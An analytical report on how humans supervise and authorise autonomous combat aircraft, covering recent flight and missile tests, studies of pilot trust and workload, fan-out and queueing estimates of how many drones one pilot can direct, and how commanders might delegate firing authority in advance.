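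In the X-62A's earlier ACE flights, the agent received its opponent's position and motion directly, as the 2025 paper *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* points out. The most recent experiments addressed this weakness. In April 2026, a test programme called HAVE HEAT connected an agent to Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor carried under the aircraft. The agent used live readings from the pod to steer towards airborne targets, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.

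An intercept is simpler than a dogfight because the agent has to reach a suitable position near another aircraft, not defeat one that fights back. Still, the move to live sensor data matters for control because it adds a possible source of error. When an agent with perfect information makes a bad turn, the fault lies in its choice or in the software that carries it out. When the agent relies on an infrared sensor, the fault may also lie in what it has detected, and a supervisor who sees only the turn can't tell which of these went wrong. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not report how many intercepts failed or whether the pilots stepped in.

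A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules meant to keep the aircraft within operational limits set by its users. It also put an agent from an outside supplier on the X-62A. These tests matter for CCAs because the Air Force buys their mission software separately from the jets. If the limits hold only for an agent that their designers know well, a new supplier or a software update could make them fail. Kohler does not give the results of the rule tests. The next stage of the X-62A's upgrade will add a radar and modern data links, which should allow tests closer to the way CCAs would fight.

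The Air Force is also extending this work beyond one unusual aircraft. Its VENOM programme has modified six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Svan (2026). The modified jets began flying in June 2026, and agents took control in July. The new equipment lets an agent control the flight surfaces and thrust without changing the F-16's core software. A test pilot handled the take-off and then monitored the agent, which flew the aircraft for most of the flight. The pilot can switch between human and agent control at any time, which DARPA (2026) calls human-on-the-loop testing.

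Here "on the loop" means watching an agent fly, not supervising its decision to shoot. The announcements describe the July flights as tests of autonomous flight and give no combat results. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, the combat practice has taken place in simulation, where VENOM's agents have progressed from one-on-one to two-on-two fights, both within and beyond visual range. DARPA next intends to use the aircraft to test several agents at once, and eventually to have human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

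VENOM should in time provide many flights on several standard aircraft, which the X-62A could not. With enough flights, testers could estimate how often pilots have to step in and how quickly they do it. Valpiani, by then a general managing the programme at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat agents will perform in war and how far people can trust them.

### Who authorised the missile shots?

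Agents on crewed test aircraft have fired only simulated weapons. Uncrewed fighters have fired real missiles, but under much simpler conditions than the dogfights. In the firings where the sequence is known, the aircraft waited for a person to tell it to attack, whereas the X-62A's safety pilots could stop an agent that was already acting.

| Test | Weapon and target | Who authorised it, and how |
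|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, November 2025 | Gökdoğan missile at a target drone | Not established |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | AIM-120 at a jet-powered target drone | An operator aboard a radar aircraft cleared the attack |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Inert AIM-120 at a digital target | An operator tasked the aircraft to attack |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | AIM-120 at a digital target | An operator, under Air Force policy; no details released |
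| MQ-28, announced December 2026 | Guided bomb at a ground target | A Boeing operator at a ground station approved the attack |

*Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) reported that Turkey's Kizilelma hit an aerial target beyond visual range for the first time on 29 November 2025. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aircraft launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles in the test, one of them at a physical target drone. Trevithick's summary of the test does not identify who approved the launch. In July 2026 the aircraft also hit a target at sea with a supersonic missile fired from more than 120 kilometres away, its manufacturer Baykar announced in Hürriyet Daily News' *Bayraktar KIZILELMA completes supersonic missile firing test*. These shots show that an uncrewed jet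 can carry and launch such weapons, but they are not evidence for any particular form of human control.

The MQ-28's first shot, at the Woomera range in South Australia, had a clearer chain of command. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* quotes Boeing's Amy List as calling it the first time an autonomous aircraft had completed an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F found and tracked the target, the MQ-28 moved into range, and an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, authorised the attack. The person who approved the shot was therefore farther from it than the F/A-18F crew, but had a wider view of the battle and was not flying a fighter at the same time.

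That division gives the authorising officer more attention to spare than a fighter pilot would have, but it makes the shot depend on links between aircraft. Those links are easier to maintain on a test range than in combat, where an enemy could jam them and leave the MQ-28 in an ideal firing position without permission to shoot. The test could be run without deciding what the aircraft should do in that case.

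In the MQ-28's later bomb test, the software did more before a person became involved. The aircraft flew itself to a release position over the Point Mugu range in California and chose its route to reduce its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station then authorised the attack, according to Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*. The person who gave approval was therefore a company employee working on a test range, under none of the pressures of wartime command.

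The first US shot, from Anduril's YFQ-44A in July 2026, used a "digital target" that existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert. Mark Shushnar, who runs Anduril's aircraft business, said the company's Lattice software took in a track of the target, an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired as instructed. By his account, a human chose to attack a particular target and software carried out the steps that followed, which matches the semi-autonomous use described earlier.

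How much control the operator had depends on details that remain secret. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile had been "tracking the target", but he declined to say more about the test, citing operational security. It would matter whether the operator gave the order one second or ten minutes before launch, and whether the aircraft requested confirmation once it was in range. If the order came early, the operator had time to change it, provided that the link worked and the aircraft accepted the change. A last-moment order would have been based on newer information but left less time to cancel it.

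General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the Navy's China Lake range, again at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Air Force policy required an operator to decide on every weapon release in this test too, but the service's announcement, as quoted by Rogoway, omits where the operator was and what order that person gave.

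Digital targets remove much of the operator's work of understanding the situation, which was the slowest step in the earlier missile example. The operator didn't have to ask whether the track might be an airliner, because the testers had created it. Even the physical target drones in the Turkish and Australian tests were known targets on closed ranges. The tests therefore show that a person's order can pass through the software and launch a missile, but not whether that person would have had time to understand an ambiguous track or would have noticed that the software had selected the wrong one.

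Before each aircraft fired, the Air Force used flights and simulations to check that it executed operators' commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force and Rogoway. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot also gave an FQ-44 high-level directives in flight. A harder test would be to cancel an ordered attack after the aircraft has begun it, with the link delayed or the operator busy with something else. Neither Trevithick nor Rogoway reports such a test.

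## How well do pilots supervise autonomous aircraft?

Experiments suggest that pilots can monitor an agent while doing a second job, at least for the length of a practice dogfight, and that the right cockpit aid makes this easier. Researchers know much less about whether those pilots would notice the agent making a mistake. Most studies measured pilots' trust in the software, their workload or how well the mission went, and a supervisor can do well on all three but still fail to catch a bad decision.

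Unlike the X-62A's safety pilots, a pilot directing several CCAs will also have to fly a fighter, and will quickly run out of time when more than one CCA needs a decision.

### Trust calibration and automation bias

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its actual reliability. A pilot can under-rely on a sound agent by repeatedly overruling it, or over-rely on a faulty one by going along with it. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, people who trust a system too much leave it alone for too long, while those who trust it too little spend so long supervising it that their other work suffers.

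Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a common cause of over-reliance. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, such as by approving a shot at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. It can also lead a person to miss a problem because the software has raised no alarm, such as when a CCA drifts towards a neutral border. With good software, most checks turn out to be unnecessary, so people gradually stop making them.

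A good overall score can hide this problem. Suppose the software recommends 100 shots, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A pilot who approves everything makes the right call 90 times without supervising anything. A pilot who refuses 8 of the 10 wrong shots but also 15 of the right ones makes the right call only 83 times, but prevents eight wrongful attacks. Whether that is worth 15 missed chances depends on who was in those eight aircraft. To tell these two pilots apart, an experimenter has to plant wrong recommendations and count how many each pilot refuses.

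*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) surveyed experts, and respondents said they would trust an agent more if they understood its decision logic and if it indicated how confident it was, and less if it surprised them. One was "not a fan of 'on the loop'" and preferred to be in the loop, and another expected to lose trust in an agent that acted without permission. These answers don't establish whether trust in an agent is justified, because an agent can explain itself clearly and still be wrong, and a surprising manoeuvre may be a good one.

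### Watching an agent dogfight

DARPA's ACE programme, which produced the X-62A dogfights, also paid for research on pilots' trust in AI. SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase with help from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*. The team wanted to measure how much pilots trusted the dogfighting software, compare that with the software's capability, and then bring the two into line by adjusting the trust. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* describes the question as whether pilots trust the AI or take the controls back from it.

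Earlier researchers had mostly asked people about their trust in autonomy after the event. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues looked for signs of trust they could measure during a flight. Nine evaluation pilots from the Air Force Test Pilot School took part in nine live-flight scenarios. In each, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a mission-management task. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and performance on the mission-management task.

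Highland and colleagues identified three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot looked over to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. These agreed with conventional trust questionnaires, but they can't yet distinguish good judgement from complacency. A pilot who hardly glances at the agent may have correctly concluded that it is reliable, or may have stopped paying attention. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. That would take an independent measure of how well the agent was performing at each moment, which SoarTech's team also set out to collect.

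Workload also changes during a fight. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines which moments of air combat strain a pilot most while an agent flies, considering factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. The agent probably needs the most supervision when the aircraft are close together. If the pilot's other work also peaks then, the pilot can be overloaded at that moment even when their average workload is acceptable.

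The most recent of the Iowa experiments, part-funded by ACE, tested an attention calibration system, an aid meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do non-flying combat tasks with and without the aid during live air combat manoeuvres, while an agent appeared to control the aircraft. Smith and Schnell recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the aid, performance and trust went up and workload went down.

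This is encouraging for cockpit design, since pilots evidently benefit from help in dividing their attention between two jobs. The increase in trust is harder to interpret. It made the pilots' trust better calibrated if they had trusted the agent too little before, but worse if they had trusted it too much. Better-directed attention may make it reasonable to rely on the agent more, because the pilot is likelier to catch its errors, but checking this needs a test in which the agent makes errors. The agents' control of the aircraft was also simulated, so the pilots did not face the odd mistakes that a learned agent can make in a real jet.

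### Sharing one aircraft with software

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studied a person and an agent that could pass control of the same aircraft back and forth. After 20 minutes of training, each participant flew a French Rafale fighter on a strike mission in the STAR-SKY simulator. They had to hit several ground targets under time pressure, refuel in the air after the second strike, and avoid no-fly zones and surface-to-air missiles. They also handled the radio and marked up a map using information from a drone.

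Everyone flew six sessions, two under each of three arrangements. In one, the participant had no help. In another, the participant could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the remaining one, an agent offered to take over and fly to the next goal, and the participant accepted or refused. The averages were:

| Arrangement | Mission score | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
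|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| Agent offers to take over | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 | 4.4 |

The ordinary autopilot raised the mission score by 17 points, and the agent added a further 7.5. The agent's clearest benefit was in alertness, which participants rated much higher with the agent than with either alternative. Having to keep answering the agent's offers may have kept them alert, despite the common worry that automation makes people drowsy.

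The sample was probably very small. Paul and colleagues call this a pilot study and don't state how many people took part or whether any were pilots. Nearly all their averages are consistent with eight flights per arrangement, which would mean four people flying each one twice. If each flight had three targets, as an example map in the paper suggests, participants would have missed 8 of 24 strikes with no help, 3 with the autopilot and 2 with the agent. The agent's advantage over the autopilot would then be a single strike. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because the paper lists the sessions in the order no help, autopilot, agent, and then repeats that sequence. If participants flew them in that order, they had the most practice in each round when they flew with the agent.

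More important for supervision, the paper doesn't report how often participants refused the agent's offer, or how often they should have. In a time-critical situation, the system may also let the agent take control without giving the pilot a choice. The pilot would then lose the right to refuse when there is the least time to decide.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, offer a closer look at why pilots take control back. From 2021 to 2023, the Canadian company Ribbit accumulated about 200 hours of tests with a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could disengage the software at any time. Afterwards, two of the test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit video and flight data and rated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute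 trust). They also rated how much trust the situation had demanded. In this model a pilot intervenes when the trust demanded exceeds the trust the pilot has:

intervene if required trust > actual trust

A pilot may therefore take over because the situation has become riskier, even though the aircraft is performing exactly as before. During take-off and landing, the pilots' hands hovered over the disengage switch. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off raised their stress and lowered their trust, even when it was safe. In cruise, where the software always held its path more precisely than the test pilot did, trust grew slowly.

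Some of their reluctance had little to do with the software's ability. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because they found the software too gentle. In tests that required rocking the aircraft at increasing speeds, they accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves, although they knew the software had finer control. These pilots were experienced and had good information, but they still under-relied on the software. This did no harm in a light aeroplane, but a combat pilot who takes over for similar reasons could spoil a good attack or an escape.

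The ratings have weaknesses. The five people reconstructed their trust from recordings long after they had acted, and they knew how each flight had ended. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues concede that their approach can't yet make numerical predictions of trust. Still, it is more useful than a questionnaire score for describing why a competent pilot moves a hand towards the switch.

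### Directing a second aircraft

In both of those studies the supervisor sat, or seemed to sit, in the aircraft being supervised. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the CCA arrangement because each participant flew one aircraft and directed another. The 60 participants were university students and staff, and nearly all regularly played video games. In a two-dimensional computer game, the participant and a software agent each flew an aircraft over a map and identified targets as neutral or hostile. To identify a hostile target's weapon, an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range and risk damage. Each participant played four rounds of four minutes.

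Participants could leave the agent in automatic mode, set its search area and type of target, or send it to particular points on the map. Before the game, one group of 20 read a six-page description of the agent, another practised with it for a round, and a control group received only basic instructions.

All the groups spent more than 70 per cent of their time in the middle mode, in which they set priorities and the agent worked out the flying. Individuals varied widely, though. Some never sent the agent a command in any of the four rounds. Seven others micromanaged it with streams of waypoints and neglected their own aircraft, and these players often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. Six participants said they had avoided the automatic mode because they didn't understand it and were unwilling to experiment once the score counted.

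How people prepared changed how they relied on the agent. Those who had read the description used direct commands more and automatic mode less than the others. Those who had practised with the agent were more willing to use automatic mode, at least in the early rounds. Average scores barely differed, at 1,275 for the control group, 1,287 for those who read the description and 1,295 for those who practised.

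Few participants could reliably predict what the agent would do. One quiz question asked whether it would fly to a single nearby target or a more distant cluster. It was answered correctly by 45 per cent of the control group, 60 per cent of the readers and 47 per cent of those who had practised, which is not much better than chance. This agent followed a few fixed rules and by default went to the nearest suitable target. A learned combat agent would be far harder to predict, and a supervisor who can't predict an agent has to wait for it to act before objecting.

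Workload makes supervision worse and can also distort trust. In a simulated search-and-rescue experiment, Hartzler and Scielzo found that higher workload was associated with significantly poorer results. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people had to keep a moving target lined up while automation handled a monitoring task. When the tracking became harder, they looked at the automation less often and trusted it less. The suggested reason is that they saw too little of its behaviour to judge it accurately.

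Busy people did not trust the automation more, even though they needed it more. People can rely on automation they do not trust. A pilot in a hard fight may distrust the CCAs but still leave them unsupervised for lack of time. That pilot would report low trust on a questionnaire, yet the aircraft would get as little oversight as if the pilot trusted them completely.

### Reading across from students and simulators

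None of these experiments combined combat pilots, several uncrewed aircraft and an agent that sometimes makes serious mistakes. The gap is typical of the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which were laboratory studies with limited application to the real world.

Using non-pilots could bias the results in either direction. Fighter pilots train for years to divide their attention, so fewer of them might become overwhelmed. But they are also used to being in control, and Bowers and colleagues wonder whether the traits behind micromanagement are common among people who choose high-stakes careers. The seven micromanagers are good evidence that the problem can occur, but the 12 per cent rate is not a reliable estimate for F-22 pilots.

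A simulator removes the fear and the physical sensations of flight. In the Canadian tests, vibration and pitching clearly affected whether pilots trusted the software, and a desktop game reproduces neither. This makes the game more like the CCA case in one respect, because a pilot in an F-22 can't feel what a CCA several miles away is doing either. But the pilot still feels the F-22 and knows that someone may be shooting at it, which no simulator can reproduce.

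Small samples are most limiting when failures are rare. If researchers planted a dangerous error in a flight trial and all nine pilots caught it, the true share of pilots who would miss it could still be as high as 28 per cent. A clean record would leave a lot of doubt, as it does with the X-62A's unused switch. The existing trials with pilots are large enough to show that an aid or a measurement technique works in principle, but far too small to establish how often a trained supervisor fails.

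These experiments also provide more evidence of under-reliance than over-reliance. Researchers could easily see pilots reaching for the switch and participants refusing to use automatic mode, because those are actions. Over-reliance becomes visible only when the software makes a mistake and nobody objects, so the best-known cases come from accidents with air defence weapons rather than experiments.

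### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run by calculating the *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to check it and give it new instructions, including the time spent remembering what it was doing. While one aircraft operates unattended, the person can deal with others in turn. Neglect time divided by interaction time gives the number of other aircraft, and adding 1 for the unattended aircraft gives the total that one person can supervise.

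Suppose that each CCA on a quiet patrol can run for 60 seconds between exchanges with the pilot, and each exchange takes 15 seconds. The fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. In a fight, the same aircraft might need attention again after 10 seconds, which reduces the fan-out to 10/15 + 1, or about 1.7, so a pilot who could manage five on patrol can't keep up with two. An official ratio of CCAs to fighters therefore means little unless it states which phase of the mission it applies to.

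The formula also assumes that the supervisor has no other work. If a fighter pilot can give the CCAs only a fraction f of the time, the number falls in proportion:

aircraft supervised = f × (neglect time / interaction time + 1)

A pilot who spends half the time flying and fighting can supervise two CCAs on patrol, because half of 5 is 2.5. At the proposed ratios, with exchanges of 15 seconds, each aircraft would have to manage alone for 75 seconds at a time if that pilot directed three CCAs, and for 225 seconds, nearly four minutes, if the pilot directed eight. The planned missile shot in the earlier example had a decision window of 50 seconds, so a whole engagement could begin and end between two of the pilot's exchanges with the same aircraft.

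Trust also affects these figures. Neglect time is meant to describe the aircraft, but in practice it depends on when the pilot chooses to check on it. A pilot who trusts the agent too much will leave it alone for longer, and so will appear able to handle more aircraft until something goes wrong with one of them. If one person directs eight CCAs in a trial without incident, the software may be excellent, or the person may not have been supervising it.

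Fan-out is calculated as if requests arrived at convenient intervals. In combat they are likely to bunch, because one enemy formation can prompt every CCA to request permission at once. Suppose four CCAs simultaneously request approval to fire, each decision takes the pilot 6 seconds, and each request lapses after 15 seconds. The pilot answers the first at 6 seconds and the second at 12, but can't answer the third until 18, so only two of the four get a decision in time.

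This problem would not show up in the pilot's average workload. If such a burst came once every two minutes, answering all four requests would take 24 seconds, a fifth of the pilot's time, yet half the requests would still lapse. The CCAs would lose two chances to fire if the human were in the loop, and two of them would fire without review if the human were on the loop. The display's design also affects which two requests lapse, because a pilot will tend to start at the top of the list, and a badly ordered list can leave the most doubtful shot until last.

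Delays grow steeply even when requests arrive at random instead of all together. If each decision takes the same time s, and decisions keep the pilot busy for a share ρ of the time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the pilot starts on a request:

average wait = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

If each decision takes 6 seconds and a request arrives every 10 seconds on average, ρ is 0.6 and the wait is 4.5 seconds. If requests arrive every 7 seconds, ρ rises to about 0.86 and the wait to 18 seconds. A 43 per cent increase in requests therefore quadruples the wait and pushes it past the 15-second window. The formula assumes that requests wait as long as necessary. In reality many would lapse, which would shorten the queue but leave the commander without needed answers.

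To save time, the pilot can approve all four shots as a group in a single 6-second decision. The Defense Department's directive would still count this as semi-autonomous use if the targets formed a specific group. But that leaves 1.5 seconds per target, and a friendly aircraft among the four would be easier to miss. Alternatively, a better display could shorten each decision. At 3 seconds each, the pilot could answer all four requests in 12 seconds. How well this works depends largely on whether 3 seconds is enough for the pilot to find a reason to refuse.

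### An F-22 pilot directs a CCA

The Air Force has started testing the arrangement in the air, so far with one uncrewed aircraft at a time. The first trials used the MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone, as a stand-in for a CCA. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled one with a tablet in the cockpit, in a demonstration that the companies funded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. In another exercise in February 2026, the pilot's commands covered tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, combat air patrol and what General Atomics called airborne threat engagement, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*.

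The first test with an actual CCA followed in early October 2026. Crewed fighters had flown alongside both types of CCA that summer but had not controlled them. In the October test, the Air Force said, the F-22 pilot issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A", and the drone's software turned them into dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Stassis reports that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", the American football player who calls the play and leaves team-mates to carry out their parts.

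A pilot needs to give orders at that level to supervise more than one aircraft. Steering by waypoints takes constant attention, as it did for the seven micromanagers in the Georgia Tech game, while an order to patrol an area may occupy a CCA for minutes. The test showed that the radio link, the cockpit controls and the drone's software could work together well enough for a pilot to give such orders in flight. This was an advance on Anduril's earlier work, which used hardware tests on the ground.

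With only one drone, however, the pilot never had to choose which aircraft to attend to, and no queue of drones could form. The combat tasks were simulated, so a mistaken target would have harmed no one. Estimating fan-out requires knowing how long each exchange took and how long the YFQ-44A could then go without another, but the Air Force's description includes neither figure. It would also help to know whether the pilot's own flying suffered. A follow-up could give the same pilot two drones, then four, and have one of them propose a target that the pilot should refuse.

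Senior officials are worried about this too. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey is the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, which is buying the CCAs. He told a military simulation and training conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in the force generally. Trevithick reported that he then warned about uncrewed aircraft, saying "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". This was a professional judgement, not an experimental result, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in a programme that his own office runs.

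Cropsey wants the cockpit to work like a mobile phone, with a simple screen in front of complicated electronics. Software would combine data from every available sensor and give the person responsible for lethal decisions a "largely intuitive" choice. He also wants those decisions to be faster, which would save all four requests in the queueing example.

But the simplification moves much of the judgement from the pilot to the software. Someone has to decide which sensor readings to combine and which contradictions to show or hide, and a pilot who sees only one symbol marked "hostile" has little to check it against. A display that is easy to use and usually right can also encourage automation bias. Cropsey proposed testing such designs in virtual environments before anyone's life depends on them. Those trials could easily include errors planted behind the simple display, to measure how many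 pilots notice them.

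## What can a commander decide before the fight?

A pilot who can answer only two of four requests in time needs to receive fewer requests. The obvious way to reduce them is delegation, which means giving an agent authority to act within stated limits without asking again. The commander then controls the agent by setting these limits in advance. At that point the commander has hours to think and can consult lawyers, but can't see the situation in which the aircraft will act.

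People have long managed one another by delegating. Miller argues in *Delegation Architectures* that a supervisor who delegates stays responsible for the outcome, decides how detailed the instructions should be, and has to know what the subordinate can't do. The two also need a shared language for tasks and limits, which is harder to achieve with software. A human wingman who hears "stay close" can work out a sensible distance, but an agent needs a number or a rule for calculating one.

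### Orders that air forces already give in advance

US fighters and ground-based air defences work under one of three weapons control orders:

- *Weapons hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- *Weapons tight*: fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. This is the normal setting.
- *Weapons free*: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

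An agent may fire on an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight, so the commander's choice between them settles most doubtful cases before they arise.

Commanders can apply different orders to different areas, weapons and kinds of target at the same time. They also give permission to prepare an attack, such as by sending a fighter to intercept, separately from permission to carry it out. A commander could let a CCA move into firing position by itself but keep the decision to fire.

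When identification is poor, commanders have reason to keep the decision to fire at a higher level. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations*, the officer in charge of air defence can pass authority to fire down to a regional radar and control centre, but it may go no lower when identification is difficult.

Commanders need to take particular care over self-defence in orders for escorts. The right of self-defence applies under all three weapons control orders, but the U.S. Air Force warns that it may not extend to defending others. Commanders normally cover that in special instructions. Without them, a CCA under weapons hold might be allowed to protect itself but not the crewed aircraft beside it.

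These orders also rely on people to handle situations the orders don't cover. If a ground missile unit loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility and carries on under the last orders received. A CCA has no commander on board, so its orders must cover more situations.

### Seven limits in one order

Suppose four CCAs are escorting a crewed radar aircraft over the sea, and an F-22 pilot is directing them. Before take-off, the mission commander sets these limits:

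| Limit | The escort order | What the aircraft must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only over a marked patch of open sea | Its own position and the target's |
| Time | 14:00 to 15:30 | The time |
| Targets | Enemy combat aircraft closing on the radar aircraft | The target's type and course |
| Identification | No friendly or civil transponder reply, and radar signals of an enemy type | What the target is transmitting |
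| Weapons | AIM-120 missiles only | Which weapon it has selected |
| Shots | One per CCA | How many it has fired |
| Lost link | After 10 seconds, attack only targets the pilot has already approved; after 3 minutes, go to a holding area | Time since the last valid message |

Even the simple limits need careful wording. A target flying at 300 metres per second covers 9 kilometres during a 30-second missile flight, so a CCA could fire at an aircraft inside the area and hit it outside. The commander can prevent this by requiring the target to be at least 10 kilometres inside the edge at launch. A limit of four shots for the formation would require the CCAs to keep a shared count, which they could lose if jamming cut the links between them. A limit of one shot per aircraft avoids this problem because each CCA can keep its own count.

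### Levels, plays and changing authority

The order still has to specify how much the agent may do before a person responds. Engineers often describe this with levels of automation, which run from full human control to full machine control. *Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts a NASA scale with eight levels. At the fourth level, *task delegation*, the software proposes a task and goes ahead if the person doesn't choose one in time. *Play delegation* gives the person time to veto an action before it starts, and *goal delegation* allows intervention only afterwards. Under *mission delegation*, the top level, the person sets the goal but can't intervene or get updates.

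Van Tuijn and colleagues classify task delegation as "in the loop", which can mislead because the software acts if the person stays silent. A weapon that worked this way would usually be called "on the loop". Goal delegation also suits missiles poorly, because the right to intervene after launch is of little use if nobody can call the missile back.

In playbook delegation, a person picks a ready-made plan, called a play as in American football, adjusts its parameters and orders the robots to carry it out, according to *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016). Miller describes a prototype for planning uncrewed combat missions in which the user might choose "airfield denial". The software has a template for this play with approach, attack and departure phases, so the user supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software then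 fills in the details or reports that it can't, for example if the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a plan for several aircraft.

This could save a pilot a lot of time. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports that a flexible interface improved performance in three experiments, in which participants used plays, waypoints or both to direct up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. But the game doesn't test whether people and software interpret a play in the same way when the consequences are lethal. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* argues that delegation requires both sides to share a model of how each task breaks down into smaller ones. If the pilot thinks "escort" includes chasing an attacker that flees, but the programmers left that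 out, the aircraft won't give chase, and the pilot will learn this only during the fight.

Miller lists instructions a supervisor can give besides a plan. For the escorts, "keep the radar aircraft safe" would be a goal, "don't cross the coast" a prohibition, and "keep two CCAs within 20 kilometres" a stipulation that any plan must satisfy. A supervisor can also give a *policy*, which ranks outcomes from best to worst and is meant for circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

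A commander can also make the authority to fire depend on conditions. In the escort order, the pilot must approve each target that is more than 40 kilometres from the radar aircraft. Inside that distance, a CCA may fire unless the pilot objects within 15 seconds. This rule goes beyond current Air Force policy, which says that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. A pilot who wasn't already following the target would probably object too late, since the pilot in the earlier missile example took 25 seconds to respond.

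Van Tuijn and colleagues recommend varying authority according to how sensitive an action is, with some actions locked to human approval for the whole mission. They tested their designs on a scenario with uncrewed boats. Two naval experts had no consistent preference between task and goal delegation, and two others supported a mixture, but four opinions are weak evidence. Van Tuijn and colleagues also acknowledge that switching modes can leave an operator unsure who is in control.

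In *Human-On-the-Loop*, Verney and Vinçotte (2021) propose a human veto as the norm for decisions in a fighter cockpit. Software would act alone only for a limited time, in an "exceptional but defined situation" such as missile defence. Both are retired French air force officers who work for Airbus, which has a commercial interest in such systems, but they are wary of learned software. They think using it in real time for command is "probably not desirable" without prior validation, because its solutions are unpredictable.

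### When can an order carry responsibility?

A commander could set all seven limits without understanding what they allow. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive* to prevent this. It is modelled on the documents patients use to make decisions about their medical treatment in case they later can't decide for themselves. A commander would prepare the directive before deployment, when there is time to deliberate, and would be accountable for what the system then does.

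She sets three conditions for that responsibility. First, the commander needs *autonomy*, which coercion, manipulation or automation bias would undermine. Second, the commander needs *knowledge* of the system, the circumstances and the likely consequences. The third condition is *capability*, which includes reasoning about hypothetical cases and probabilities, and knowing when the system will stop. A commander who signed the escort order without learning how often the software misidentifies airliners would fail the knowledge condition, even if the order was precise.

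Devitt proposes meeting these conditions through rehearsal. Commanders would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and would slow simulated fights down enough to examine each decision. The directive would cover nine subjects, including the system's capabilities, its authorised missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records needed for a later review. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. The seven limits in the escort order would be only part of such a directive.

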